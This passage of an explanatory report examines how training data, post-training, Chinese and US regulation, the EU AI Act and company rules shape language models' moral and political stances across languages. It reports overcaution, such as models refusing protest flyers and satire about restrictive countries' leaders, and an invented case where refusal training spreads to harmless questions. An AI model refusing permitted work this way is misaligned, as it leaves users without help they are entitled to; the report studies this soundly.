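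The preference seems to be real. It persisted when the question was reworded, and telling Qwen to answer as neutrally as possible reduced it by only about half. Qwen also favoured Zhaodong, an invented country with a Chinese-sounding name, over another invented country, Bretherland, so it wasn't just relying on facts about the real China.

The French model, Mistral, favoured France only when prompted in French. Its log-odds for France rose from −1.46 in English (about 4 to 1 against) to +0.45 in French (about 1.6 to 1 in favour). This evidence is limited because the English score covers only a small part of what the model might have written. Mistral usually started its English answers with something other than the letters A or B, which had a combined probability of only 9 per cent, compared with 60 per cent in French. There was also no other French model available to check the result.

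### Whether the two findings conflict

Bladon and Bent's *It's the Humans, Not the Data* and the study by Waight and colleagues measured different things, so their findings may be compatible, although the first paper's title suggests otherwise. Waight and colleagues asked open questions about leaders and institutions, the main subjects of state media. Bladon and Bent asked about invented conflicts and deliberately left out Taiwan, Tiananmen and Xinjiang, where they expected Chinese developers' preferences to be strongest. They tested models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and warn that larger ones may behave differently. Their main result is also about English prompts, while most of Waight and colleagues' results compare English with another language. Post-training could be the source of Qwen's preference in English even if Chinese text is the source of GPT's more favourable answers in Chinese.

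The base models also provide some support for the pre-training account. Bladon and Bent report that switching the prompt from English to Chinese moved all seven towards China, by 0.06 to 0.81, with an average of about 0.3. The average for the chat models was 0.5, but chance could explain the difference. So a small effect of language seems to be present before post-training begins. However, Claude wrote the translations in the style of Xinhua, China's state news agency, and that style, rather than the language, might have caused the shift.

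Another possibility is that a tendency learned from text shows only after post-training. A base model has read both Chinese officials and their critics, and it can continue a passage in either voice. Imagine one that answers like an official half the time and like a critic the other half. If officials choose China in 95 per cent of conflicts and critics in 5 per cent, the model will choose China with a probability of

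0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.5

which gives log-odds of 0. Now suppose that post-training makes it always answer like an official. The probability rises to 0.95 and the log-odds to +2.94, almost exactly Qwen's score. Bladon and Bent's test would record a neutral base model and a strongly biased chat model, even though the model had learned the official view in pre-training and post-training had only selected it. They accept that their base models may have preferences that the test didn't bring out.

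The Llama 2 experiment fits this explanation. Waight and colleagues tested the copies only after post-training, which was the same for all of them, so any difference between them must have come from the text they were trained on earlier. But post-training also mattered, because the scripted articles had less effect when the researchers translated the question-answering examples into Chinese. A developer could therefore unintentionally change how much state media affects a model's Chinese answers by using more Chinese examples in post-training.

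The reward models used in post-training can carry preferences from pre-training. A *reward model* is a language model that scores possible answers, and developers often use one to train the chat model to produce answers that score highly. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found that reward models built on Llama and on Gemma differed in which values they scored highly, and traced the differences to the base models. The differences persisted when the researchers trained their own reward models on the same preference data. Some of what looks like the influence of human raters may therefore come from the text used to pre-train the reward model's base model.

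Other evidence suggests that post-training doesn't always change how a model rates countries. Ryan, Held and Yang (2024), in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, collected 554 questions from Reddit, such as which country has the best flag, and had models rank the world's countries on them. The ranking produced by Starling, a reward model, was very similar to Americans' opinions in Gallup polls, with a correlation of 0.93 for 2017. But the chat model trained with Starling still ranked countries much as its base model, Mistral 7B, did, and so did other chat models built on Mistral.

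Ryan and colleagues suggest that questions about countries probably didn't come up in the preference training, so the model kept the opinions it already had. If so, the content of the training data matters as much as the stage of training, and Qwen's shift is unlikely to be a side effect of training on, say, maths problems. Bladon and Bent can't tell whether Alibaba intended the shift.

### An experiment that could decide between them

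Researchers could test the two accounts with the same two-by-two design that Li and colleagues used to separate the language of the story from the language of the reasoning. A developer would train two base models that are identical except that only one has state-coordinated media in its pretraining text. It would then post-train two chat models from each base model, for example one with ratings from people in China and one with ratings from people in the United States. Comparing chat models that differ only in their pretraining text would show the effect of state media, and comparing those that differ only in their raters would show the effect of the ratings.

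Testing the two base models as well would show whether a preference was hidden until post-training brought it out. The explanations predict different results for the models with and without state media in their text:

| Source of the preference | Two base models | Two chat models with the same post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training text | Different | Different |
| Post-training only | Same | Same |
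| Text, but hidden until post-training | Same | Different |

The experiment would need a test that works equally well for base and chat models. Asking for "A" or "B" does not meet that requirement, as the Mistral results showed. One option would be to give each model the start of a news report and compare the probabilities it assigns to a favourable and a critical continuation. The test should be run in both Chinese and English, because the training text might have more influence in one language and the raters more in the other.

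The main obstacle to finding where in training the differences arise is money. Waight and colleagues considered it too expensive to train many models from scratch, so they added text to an existing one. Bladon and Bent suggest a cheaper step, testing a model such as OLMo, whose developer releases copies from successive stages of training. This would show when a preference appears and whether it comes from the example answers or the ratings, but not which text or raters caused it. OLMo is also mainly an English model, so it may not be much use for studying Chinese.

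### Where stances on abortion come from

There is less evidence about personal morality, and it comes mostly from studies that didn't compare languages. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) examined the internal representations of seven base models from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families and of the chat models built on them. The five moral foundations of the older theory were already distinct in every base model. Post-training strengthened some of these distinctions and weakened others, depending on the model family. Base models therefore seem to learn from text alone what people's moral concerns are. But a model can recognise an argument about purity without agreeing with it, so this doesn't show where its stance on euthanasia comes from.

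In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked the stances of four small Llama 3 and Qwen3 models while post-training them. At many points during the training, they asked the models 550 questions on 11 topics, including abortion and immigration. GPT-4o classified each answer as supporting, neutral or opposed.

The first step of post-training is *supervised fine-tuning*, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Stances changed quickly during this step, in a direction that depended on the examples. On immigration, a Llama model trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, became 38 percentage points more likely to give a neutral answer. This likelihood came close to its peak within the first 9 per cent of the training. The same model trained on Alpaca, a set of machine-written tasks, became 15 points more likely to support immigration. These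 changes matched the examples, as about 72 per cent of the relevant WildChat answers were neutral and 67 per cent of those in Alpaca were supportive. Both collections were built for training helpful assistants, not for teaching a view of immigration.

In the next step, *preference optimisation*, the model learns from pairs of answers in which one is marked as better. Bhatia and colleagues tried three methods (PPO, DPO and SimPO) with two popular sets of preference data, and concluded that this step rarely changes a model's values much. With one of these sets, support on abortion rose by 5 to 11 points, depending on the method, which is consistent with that conclusion. The results on climate change fit it less well, since support rose by 20 points with PPO and 27 with SimPO.

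The researchers think preference training mostly caused small changes in stance because the preferred and rejected answers usually took the same side and differed in length or tone. They tested this by creating about 9,500 pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it. Training a model with DPO to prefer the supportive answers increased its support for immigration by 53 points. Training it to prefer the opposing answers moved it only part of the way towards opposition. PPO, which penalises a model for moving away from its starting point, had almost no effect in either direction. The effect of preference training therefore depends on the method and on whether the paired answers disagree.

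These results may explain why Chinese and American models give such similar answers about divorce and homosexuality. WildChat's answers came from an American model, and developers anywhere can download them. If Chinese companies fine-tuned their models on similar material, the models would have learned its stances along with its helpfulness. This is speculative, since few companies say what examples they use. The similarity could also come from pre-training on the same English web text, and Bhatia and colleagues did not study how pre-training affects values.

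The importance of post-training may also vary between versions of a model. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) represented each model's values as a direction in space and measured how far instruction tuning turned it. For two small Llama 3.2 models, the angles were 83 and 89 degrees, close to the 90 degrees between unrelated directions. For the Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, the angle was less than 7 degrees. A general claim that values come from pretraining, or that they come from post-training, would therefore be wrong for some models.

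### Preference data gathered mostly in English

Much of the public data for post-training is in English. Ryan and colleagues found that English made up 87 per cent of the post-training examples for one chat model, Tülu 2, and 99.9 per cent of those for another, Zephyr. To see how such training affects opinions, they compared chat models with their base models on 245 survey questions about politics, religion, technology and other subjects that people in seven countries had answered. They measured the similarity between each model's answers and each country's as one minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence.

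The table shows how much closer Llama 2 was to Americans than to people in three other countries, in percentage points:

| Compared with | Base model | Chat model |
|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 0.3 | 4.5 |
| China | 1.4 | 3.1 |
| Nigeria | −2.5 | 3.5 |

The base model was closer to Nigerians than to Americans, but after post-training it was closer to Americans. The other chat models showed similar trends. The models' closeness to Americans relative to Germans, Australians or Brazilians didn't clearly change, so the models moved away from some non-Western countries rather than becoming distinctively American. The shifts were small, and the base model was already slightly closer to Americans than to Chinese people, so post-training added to a lean that began in pre-training.

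It isn't clear that English was the cause. Ryan and colleagues compared models that other people had released, which differed in many ways. For three of the four chat models, GPT-4 had rated the answers, so the models may have learned GPT-4's opinions. Meta used human raters for Llama 2 Chat but hasn't released the data. The language of the examples, the nationality of the raters and the preferences of an American model could each have shifted the models in the same direction. Separating these effects would require training copies of the same base model on ratings of the same English answers, one copy on ratings from, say, Nigerians and another on ratings from Americans, and then repeating the training with translated answers.

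English data also doesn't necessarily produce the same morals in every language. Aksoy found that language affected moral questionnaire scores differently from model to model, which wouldn't happen if English norms simply carried over everywhere.

Preference training may have a stronger effect in English than in other languages. *Histoires Morales* (2025) used DPO to push a Mistral model towards either moral or immoral actions in short stories, then measured perplexity, which reflects how unlikely the model rated each kind of action. Training in either direction worked in both French and English, but it opened a wider gap between the two kinds of action in English. If this holds more generally, a model given the same moral training in every language could follow that training closely in English, while its answers in other languages stayed nearer to what it had learned from text. The experiment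 used one model and actions that are clearly right or wrong, so it is only weak evidence about contested questions.

The milder verdicts that models give on Reddit quarrels in Chinese could come from the developer's raters or from Chinese writing about families in the training text, and no evidence so far shows which. *One Model, Many Morals* searched training text word for word but couldn't identify which passages a verdict came from. A more promising test would be to give the same quarrels, in English and Chinese, to the base and chat versions of one model. If the base version were already milder in Chinese, the developer's raters could not be the original cause.

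## Laws and company rules that shape the answers

Governments and companies can influence a model during training by controlling which text it learns from and which answers raters are told to prefer. They can also change the service around a finished model. The company that runs a chatbot can add standing instructions to every conversation (a *system prompt*) or use a separate program to block certain questions and answers.

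Training changes the model's *weights*, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so its effects remain when someone else downloads and runs the model. A filter affects only the service that uses it, so testing only a company's app can't show how the downloaded model would behave. In January 2025, for example, journalists watched DeepSeek's app begin to answer questions about the Tiananmen Square massacre before a filter replaced the text with a refusal.

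### China's test before release

The main Chinese rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China and six other agencies issued in July 2023. They require services to uphold "core socialist values". They ban content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, harms the country's image or undermines national unity, along with terrorist propaganda, ethnic hatred and obscenity. They also require developers to prevent discrimination, for instance by ethnicity, belief or sex. The measures cover services offered to the public in mainland China, but not models offered only abroad.

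The official list of core socialist values has twelve entries, including harmony, equality, patriotism and honesty. Few answers about euthanasia or a paternity test would clearly conflict with any of them. The bans on content about the state are much more specific, which fits the finding that Chinese and American models differ more on questions about states than on personal morality.

Before a company launches a service that could influence public opinion, it must carry out a security assessment and file with the CAC. A technical document from February 2024, TC260-003, set out how to do the assessment. Its successor, the national standard GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025 and keeps the same approach. The company prepares three banks of questions and draws a random sample from each. These are the thresholds in the 2024 document:

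| Question bank | Minimum size | Minimum sample | Required result |
|---|---|---|---|
| General content | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% acceptable answers |
| Questions to refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refusals |
| Questions to answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refusals |

A model has to answer questions about China's political system, history, culture and ethnic groups, among other subjects, so one that avoids politics altogether would fail. The company submits its results to the CAC's local office, and officials also question the model themselves.

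An invented example shows how this test could affect a model's answers. A new model gives unacceptable answers to 150 of the 1,000 general questions, so its developer has to correct at least 50 of them to raise its score from 85 to 90 per cent. The simplest remedy is to train the model to refuse similar questions, since a refusal contains no forbidden content. But after this training the model also refuses harmless questions, such as how the National People's Congress works. If it refuses more than 15 of the 300 questions it has to answer, it fails that part of the test. The developer then trains it on answers based on government white papers and state news reports, because wording that officials already use is the most likely to be acceptable. As a result, the model describes the political system in official language.

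A model that refuses exactly 95 per cent of the questions in the "refuse" bank would fail the test about 40 per cent of the time, because the random sample could include too many of the questions it answers. A model that refuses 97 per cent would fail about 2 per cent of the time. A developer that wants to launch on schedule will therefore aim above the required 95 per cent, and the additional training could also make the model refuse more questions outside the test.

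A company could also meet the rules by using filters. The 2024 document calls for a list of at least 10,000 keywords, which a service can use to block prompts without changing the model's weights. The rules therefore don't by themselves explain why a downloaded Chinese model would favour official positions. Perhaps training one model for domestic and foreign users is cheaper than maintaining a separate one for foreign users.

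The test's influence on models' stances is only inferred. The US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party is more confident, and its report *DeepSeek Unmasked* describes a model that "covertly censors and manipulates information pursuant to Chinese law". But researchers can't tell from a model's answers why its developer trained it that way, or whether the developer intended the result, since state media in the training text could have a similar effect. To find out, they would need to compare copies of the same model from before and after its developer prepared it for the test.

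### The US government's tests of Chinese models

The American government has measured how often Chinese models repeat official narratives. In 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), compared DeepSeek's models with American ones. According to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*, the test used 190 open questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations.

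DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with misleading Communist Party talking points in 5 per cent of its English answers and 12 per cent of its Chinese ones, compared with 2 to 3 per cent for the American models. These figures come from TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) quotes CAISI's finding that DeepSeek's models gave four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" responses as the American ones, though V3.1's rate in English was only about twice the American rate.

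CAISI later tested Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot, on a larger set of questions. On average, Kimi agreed with about 26 per cent of the party's talking points when asked about them in Chinese, much the same as DeepSeek R1, but with only 7 per cent in English and very few in Spanish and Arabic. These scores can't be compared directly with those for V3.1, which was tested on fewer questions.

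TechRepublic points out that DeepSeek's weights run locally, so the pattern appears to come from the model rather than a filter on DeepSeek's service. This is the clearest evidence that at least some of the effect is in the weights, but it doesn't show how the effect got there. If Moonshot prepared Kimi mainly for tests in Chinese, the training might have changed its Spanish answers very little. But Kimi would also repeat more talking points in Chinese if it had learned them from Chinese news.

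The American government also has a stake in the result. CAISI belongs to the Department of Commerce, whose secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the evaluation made it clear that "American AI dominates". The test counted only the Chinese Communist Party's talking points, so it couldn't have detected a model repeating those of the US government. Still, academic studies have also found that Chinese models are more favourable to China than American models are, especially when prompted in Chinese.

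### Ideological neutrality in US government purchasing

The United States has no equivalent of China's test before release, but the federal government sets conditions on the models it buys. Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), which President Trump signed on 23 July 2025, directs agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. One is truth-seeking, which means answering factual questions accurately and acknowledging uncertainty. The other is ideological neutrality, which means developers must not intentionally build "partisan or ideological judgments" into a model's answers.

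The neutrality principle has a large exception for judgments that the user asks for or can readily find out about. A developer can comply by disclosing the model's system prompt, specifications or test results. A company could therefore sell the government a model with a definite stance on abortion as long as it was open about that stance. The only ideological dogma the order names is diversity, equity and inclusion, which it says includes concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. Many of the order's critics would regard its own view of those concepts as ideological.

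The guidance for agencies came in December, in the Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). Every seller has to provide a policy on acceptable use, a summary of the model or its data, instructions for users and a way to report answers that break the principles. Agencies can also request more information, including:

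- results of bias tests, such as pairs of prompts on political topics
- any training that took place outside the United States
- changes made to comply with another government's rules
- in some cases, benchmark scores in several languages.

A seller could therefore have to disclose that a developer had changed a model to satisfy Chinese or European rules. Unlike the Chinese standard, the guidance sets no pass mark, and an agency can accept documents without running its own tests. The guidance excludes national security systems and expires after two years unless the Office extends it. Agencies had until March 2026 to update their purchasing rules, and the Department of Energy passed on the requirements in its *Unbiased AI Principles* (2026).

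The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys on behalf of much of the government, has since written a softer contract clause. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the clause drops the ban on "partisan or ideological judgments" and instead requires contractors to make "reasonable efforts" to have their models answer factual questions accurately and objectively. The government can still run automated tests for "unsolicited ideological content" and can suspend a model at any time. Contractors have seven days to report a change that materially increases bias. The clause took effect on 19 October 2026, according to the law firm Wiley in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). It covers chatbots and similar systems that handle government data, but normally not a contractor's internal use of AI.

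The privacy group EPIC (2026) and three other organisations had objected to an earlier draft, arguing that nobody could measure compliance with undefined standards such as "objectivity" and that developers might change their models to suit whichever administration was in office. The final clause dropped much of the language they criticised, but the objection still applies because the government decides what to test for. A developer that doesn't know which answers count as ideological has a reason to limit its model's answers on anything controversial. The pressure is weaker than in China, because a company that fails the test loses a contract but keeps its access to the public. If the government ends a contract for cause, the clause also caps the contractor's liability for the cost of taking the model out of service at 25 per cent of the affected order.

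Another federal proposal could affect models that the public uses. In July, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2026) proposed to treat secretly steering a model's answers towards ideological goals as possible consumer deception. *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (Arnold & Porter, 2026) explains that a company might avoid liability by disclosing its model's aims. The disclosure would have to be prominent and persistent enough to change what users expect, so a sentence deep in the terms of service would probably not be enough. The legal scholar Clay Calvert notes in *Chilling Political Dissent* (2026) that all but one of the FTC's examples of distorted answers are hypothetical.

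None of these American documents measures a change in any model's answers. Companies may well sell the government the same models that everyone else uses, so the purchasing rules could affect ordinary users too. To test this, researchers could put the same questions to versions of a model from before and after July 2025, but they would have to rule out the effects of the many other changes a company makes between versions.

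### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Developers must document how they built and tested a model, give information to companies that build products on it, follow copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. The Commission can demand documents, test models itself and fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

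None of these duties specify what a model should say about abortion, euthanasia or a head of state, but a few could affect such answers indirectly. Systemic risks include serious harm to fundamental rights, and the voluntary code of practice that accompanies the Act lists harmful manipulation among the risks to assess. A developer worried about manipulation might make its model more reluctant to argue for one side of a political question, though it could also comply by monitoring misuse. These are guesses, since no effect on moral stances has been measured. The AI Act is unlikely to explain differences between French and American models, especially since American companies that sell models in Europe have the same duties.

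The Act may be more useful for tracing where stances come from. It requires developers to document the origin of the training data, their methods for detecting bias and what they designed the model to optimise for. Regulators could use this documentation to check whether a developer had deliberately trained a model towards a position, although most of it stays confidential.

### Written rules for Claude and ChatGPT

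Some companies describe how their models should handle contested questions in much more detail than the law does. In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude, a document it uses in training. By default, Anthropic wants Claude to give balanced information on political and moral controversies, use neutral terms and not volunteer its own opinion. This reticence applies mainly where informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is unclear, as on the ethics of abortion. Where the facts are clear, Claude should state them even if some people won't like them.

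OpenAI's Model Spec, which the company has revised several times since 2024, has similar defaults. Under it, a model should have no agenda of its own, describe the significant views on a controversy fairly, and avoid presenting poorly supported claims as equal to well-supported ones. In the terms used earlier, both companies want something close to Overton pluralism on contested questions.

Anthropic's constitution treats language mostly as a practical matter. In one example, a business has told Claude to reply in formal English, and a customer writes in French. Claude has to work out whether the business wanted English or only formality. This affects which language the customer reads, but it doesn't settle whether Claude should give the same verdict on a family quarrel in both languages. Anthropic also wants Claude to be wary of flattening the world's diversity. That could justify some variation,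 but it doesn't specify how much.

Most companies, including Mistral, also publish usage policies, which tell users what they may not do with a model but give little idea of how the model should judge a dilemma. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) notes that Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI all tell users not to break local laws. xAI, the developer of Grok, also says it aims to maximise users' control.

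### Claude's answers to the World Values Survey

Written principles make a company's intentions easier to inspect, but the people who write them come from a particular culture. *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?* (Pourdavood, 2026) tested whether Claude's answers reflect a particular culture, using 55 questions from the World Values Survey on which countries differ strongly. The questions covered acts such as abortion, gender, religion, tolerance, politics and economics. Claude Sonnet 4 answered each question five times, and the study compared its answers with the averages of up to 90 countries.

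Claude's answers correlated most strongly with those of Germany (0.86), the Netherlands (0.85) and New Zealand (0.84). The United States ranked 14th (0.77) and Libya ranked last (0.28). On 31 of the 47 questions with enough valid answers, Claude's answer was outside the range of national averages. For example, it rated the justifiability of homosexuality 10 out of 10, while the highest national average was 9.02. It rated the justifiability of the death penalty 1, while the lowest national average was 1.67.

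Pourdavood concludes that Claude holds positions that no human population holds, which is true of averages but makes Claude sound stranger than it is. An average of 9.02 almost certainly means that many people in that country also answered 10, and anyone who consistently answers at the ends of the scale will nearly always fall outside the range of averages. The correlations are better evidence of a cultural lean, because they depend on which acts Claude rates higher than others.

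People rarely ask a chatbot to fill in a survey, so Pourdavood also turned each question into a request for advice. In one, a father says his 19-year-old son has come out as gay and the grandparents want him to tell his son this is wrong. Pourdavood then repeated the requests, opening each with "I'm writing to you from" and one of 12 countries, such as Sweden, Japan, Nigeria or Egypt. Claude Sonnet 4 itself rated each piece of advice on the survey's scale. Having a model grade its own answers is a risk, but a human coder who independently rated 40 of them agreed closely with the model's ratings.

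Naming a country hardly changed the advice. The average shift was about 0.11 standard deviations, and no country's shift was statistically significant. Among the 545 combinations of question and country with survey data for comparison, the rating changed in 138. It moved towards the country's own average in 83 of those (60 per cent), only slightly better than chance. Claude told users that the answer depended on their own culture or values in 3.5 per cent of replies. It was most direct about gender and the family, where 80 per cent of replies gave a clear recommendation. On abortion, euthanasia and similar acts, 76 per cent of replies presented several views but leaned towards one.

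All the prompts were in English, so the study can't show whether Claude would have given an Egyptian different advice in Arabic. It suggests that users can't reliably get advice based on local norms by telling Claude where they live.

These values seem to come from the model's weights rather than the system prompt. When Pourdavood removed the instruction to complete a survey, refusals rose from 15 to 44 per cent, but Claude's answers to the 33 questions it still answered were almost the same (a correlation of 0.98). A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, also gave very similar answers.

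It is much less certain that the constitution caused these answers. Pourdavood argues that principles such as choosing the "least discriminatory" response lead to answers at the end of a scale, because no answer discriminates less than full acceptance. This is plausible for questions about unwelcome neighbours. But the study didn't compare Claude with a copy trained without the principles, and Pourdavood acknowledges that pre-training text and human ratings may have contributed. Haslett and colleagues found a lean towards American values in Chinese models too, so a model can acquire a Western outlook without Anthropic's constitution. The principles Anthropic published in 2023 even included some about avoiding offence to non-Western audiences, but these evidently didn't make Claude's answers much less Western.

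Claude Sonnet 4 also came out in May 2025, before the current constitution, so these results don't show how effective Anthropic's newer instructions about balance are. A direct test would be to train copies of one base model on constitutions written in different countries and ask them all the same questions.

### Criticism of governments and leaders

A country's laws can also be associated with the answers of models that aren't subject to them. The Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions on Facebook and Instagram, tested this in March 2026 with ten models from six companies. It chose five countries that enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five places that have no such laws or rarely enforce them (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States).

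For each place, the researchers picked four targets, such as the president or the government as a whole. They asked the models for a protest flyer and a satirical limerick about each target, three yes-or-no opinions, and two texts that justified or depicted violence. With five repetitions, this made 14,000 prompts, of which 13,524 got a response. All the prompts were in English and came from Australia, where none of the restrictive laws apply.

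The models refused 14 per cent of the requests for flyers and limericks about the permissive places and 34 per cent of those about the restrictive ones. For China the figure was 45 per cent, according to Calvert. The Board also fitted a statistical model that accounts for differences between AI models, countries and targets. It expresses the result in odds, where a refusal rate of p has odds of p / (1 − p). Using only the two averages, the odds are higher for restrictive countries by a factor of

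(0.34 / 0.66) / (0.14 / 0.86) ≈ 3.2

The fitted factor, 8.6, is larger because it compares refusals within each model, while the averages mix models that refuse often with models that never do. The study covered only ten places, so the 95 per cent interval is wide, from 2.8 to 27.1.

The gap varied greatly between models. These are the percentages of flyers and limericks refused by the eight models for which the Oversight Board gives both figures in its main results:

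| Model | Permissive places | Restrictive countries |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16 | 59 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 7 | 35 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 4 | 30 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1 | 30 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0 | 30 |
| GPT-5.2 | 23 | 24 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0 | 0 |

The two DeepSeek models show about the same gap as Gemini 3 Pro and Llama, so Chinese regulation can't be necessary to produce it. American models also differ from one another, even two from Google, so the gap isn't inevitable.

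When asked for opinions, however, the models declined to answer yes or no equally often for both groups of countries, in 41 per cent of cases. Their refusals probably reflect the companies' choices, since Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 3 Flash usually declined, while Grok, Llama and the DeepSeek models almost never did. All 60 opinions that DeepSeek V3.2 gave about China's leaders or institutions were favourable, as were 84 per cent of the 56 that DeepSeek R1 gave. Only 2 per cent of R1's opinions about Turkey's leaders or institutions were favourable. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave few opinions about China, and 3 per cent of them were favourable.

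The models were also more likely to say that there were no good reasons to protest against restrictive governments. These answers don't necessarily show approval, since 57 per cent of them mentioned risk in their explanations, compared with 12 per cent for permissive places, and the models more often said that permissive governments deserved support. Concern for protesters' safety could likewise explain much of the difference in refusals. That concern is more reasonable for a user in Bangkok than for one in Brisbane.

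The researchers had switched off the cloud companies' optional filters, so the refusals came from the models. For DeepSeek and Llama, whose weights anyone can download, this is good evidence that the tendency to refuse is in the weights. The evidence is a little weaker for Claude and Gemini, because outsiders can't inspect everything their developers run between the prompt and the answer. The apps that most people use add further instructions and filters, so their refusal rates could be higher or lower.

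The Board does not claim to know why the models refused, but the results for Taiwan give reason to doubt that they were simply applying each country's law. Taiwan protects political criticism, yet the Board's figures work out to an average refusal rate of about 24 per cent for Taiwan, compared with 11 per cent for the other four permissive places. (The Board's breakdown for Taiwan contradicts its main results for several models, probably because some rows are mislabelled, but this doesn't affect the averages.) The models may have learned to treat subjects that are sensitive for China as risky, regardless of the law.

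A model's explanation for a refusal doesn't establish that a law or company rule caused it, because a model can produce a plausible reason without having followed any such rule. Gemini 3 Pro refused to write a flyer against the King of Thailand and cited the law against insulting the monarchy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined to criticise Xi Jinping "or any other political leader" in a protest flyer, but wrote one against Donald Trump and one against King Charles every time the researchers asked. The Board wants companies to publish the government requests they receive about their models' answers and how they responded, which would at least show which refusals were deliberate.

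## Whether newer versions of a model vary less

Early results are mixed on whether language matters less as models improve. GPT-4 was the most consistent of three models across languages in 2024, but in an informal test in March 2026, the larger models varied more with language than the smaller ones. If a model condemns somebody in Hindi because it misread the story, a better model should read it correctly and give the same verdict as in English. But some differences may come from what people have written in each language, and a more capable model could learn those differences more thoroughly.

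*Towards Cross-lingual Values Judgment* (2026) gives some support to the optimistic view. It measured how accurately Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models judged values in 14 languages. The gap between the best and worst languages was 24 percentage points for a model with 2 billion parameters and 13 points for one with 397 billion. The smaller model did worst in Korean and in Chinese, its developer's own language. However, these are two sizes of the same version, and the test scored answers as right or wrong. Testing whether moral stances vary less in newer versions would require putting the same contested questions, in the same languages, to several successive versions of one model. Hardly anyone has done this, so most of the evidence covers only part of the comparison.

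### Values in Claude's everyday advice

The largest study to compare both versions and languages is Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages*, from July 2026. It covers 309,815 anonymised conversations with Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 in the 20 languages people use most on Claude.ai. According to The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian*, the conversations come from two weeks in May 2026. Anthropic took about 5,000 conversations for each model in each language, and included only those where the user gave Claude a subjective task.

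The researchers started from 3,307 values, such as encouragement and accuracy, that *Values in the Wild* (2025) had identified in earlier conversations with Claude. They grouped these by hand into 339 broader ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then marked each of the 339 as present or absent in Claude's side of every conversation. It also recorded the task, the topic and the values the user expressed, and the researchers controlled for all three. Without these controls, Claude could seem warmer in Hindi just because Hindi speakers asked about personal troubles more often.

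Finally, the researchers looked for values that tend to appear together. Replies that are encouraging are often positive too, but less often rigorous, so these values can form a single axis with warmth at one end and rigour at the other. A conversation's position on the axis depends on which of these values appear in it. This produced four axes:

| Axis | Typical values at each end | Languages at each end |
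|---|---|---|
| Deference or caution | Accommodation; harm reduction | Arabic; English |
| Warmth or rigour | Encouragement; accuracy | Hindi and Arabic; English and Russian |
| Depth or brevity | Nuance; compliance | English; Arabic |
| Candour or execution | Intellectual honesty; results | Dutch; Indonesian |

Together, the axes capture about 15 per cent of the variation left after the controls, so they are a very coarse summary. The Decoder also notes that the two ends of each of the last two axes are not true opposites, since a conversation could show both depth and brevity, or candour and execution.

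Opus 4.7 was the most cautious of the three models. It often warned users about risks without being asked, and it challenged their assumptions more. Sonnet 4.6 was the warmest, with more humour and more praise for users' ideas. In units of the standard deviation across all conversations, Opus 4.7 averaged 0.24 towards caution and Opus 4.6 averaged 0.09 towards deference, a difference of 0.33. If the positions roughly follow a bell curve, a random Opus 4.7 conversation would be more cautious than a random Opus 4.6 one about 59 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would mean no difference. Anthropic describes the differences between models as small compared with those between conversations.

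The replies varied most in warmth and candour across languages, and most in caution and depth across models. In Anthropic's example, two people ask for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian. The Hindi speaker might think better of the plan because Claude's reply was warmer.

These are values shown in ordinary advice, not positions on abortion or euthanasia. A reply's warmth or rigor doesn't determine its moral judgment. For example, a warm reply can still tell someone that they treated their sister badly. The labelling may also account for some of the measured warmth. If Sonnet 4.6 labels the polite phrases customary in Hindi as warm, Hindi replies will score higher even when their advice is the same. Anthropic reviewed labels by hand and tested the method on 800 conversations translated into eight languages, but it couldn't rule out that some of this bias remained.

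The study also doesn't show whether newer versions vary less by language, because its main results for languages combine the three models. The combined figures would look the same whether Opus 4.7 was more or less consistent across languages than Opus 4.6.

Anthropic says it doesn't know what causes the differences. One possibility is that training Claude to express consistent values works less well in languages with little data. Another is that the kind of text differs, for instance because professional writing makes up more of the data in some languages. More data might fix the first problem but not necessarily the second. Anthropic is also unsure how much of the variation is desirable, since languages have different conversational norms and its constitution for Claude doesn't specify how values should vary between languages.

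### Newer models on China and other states

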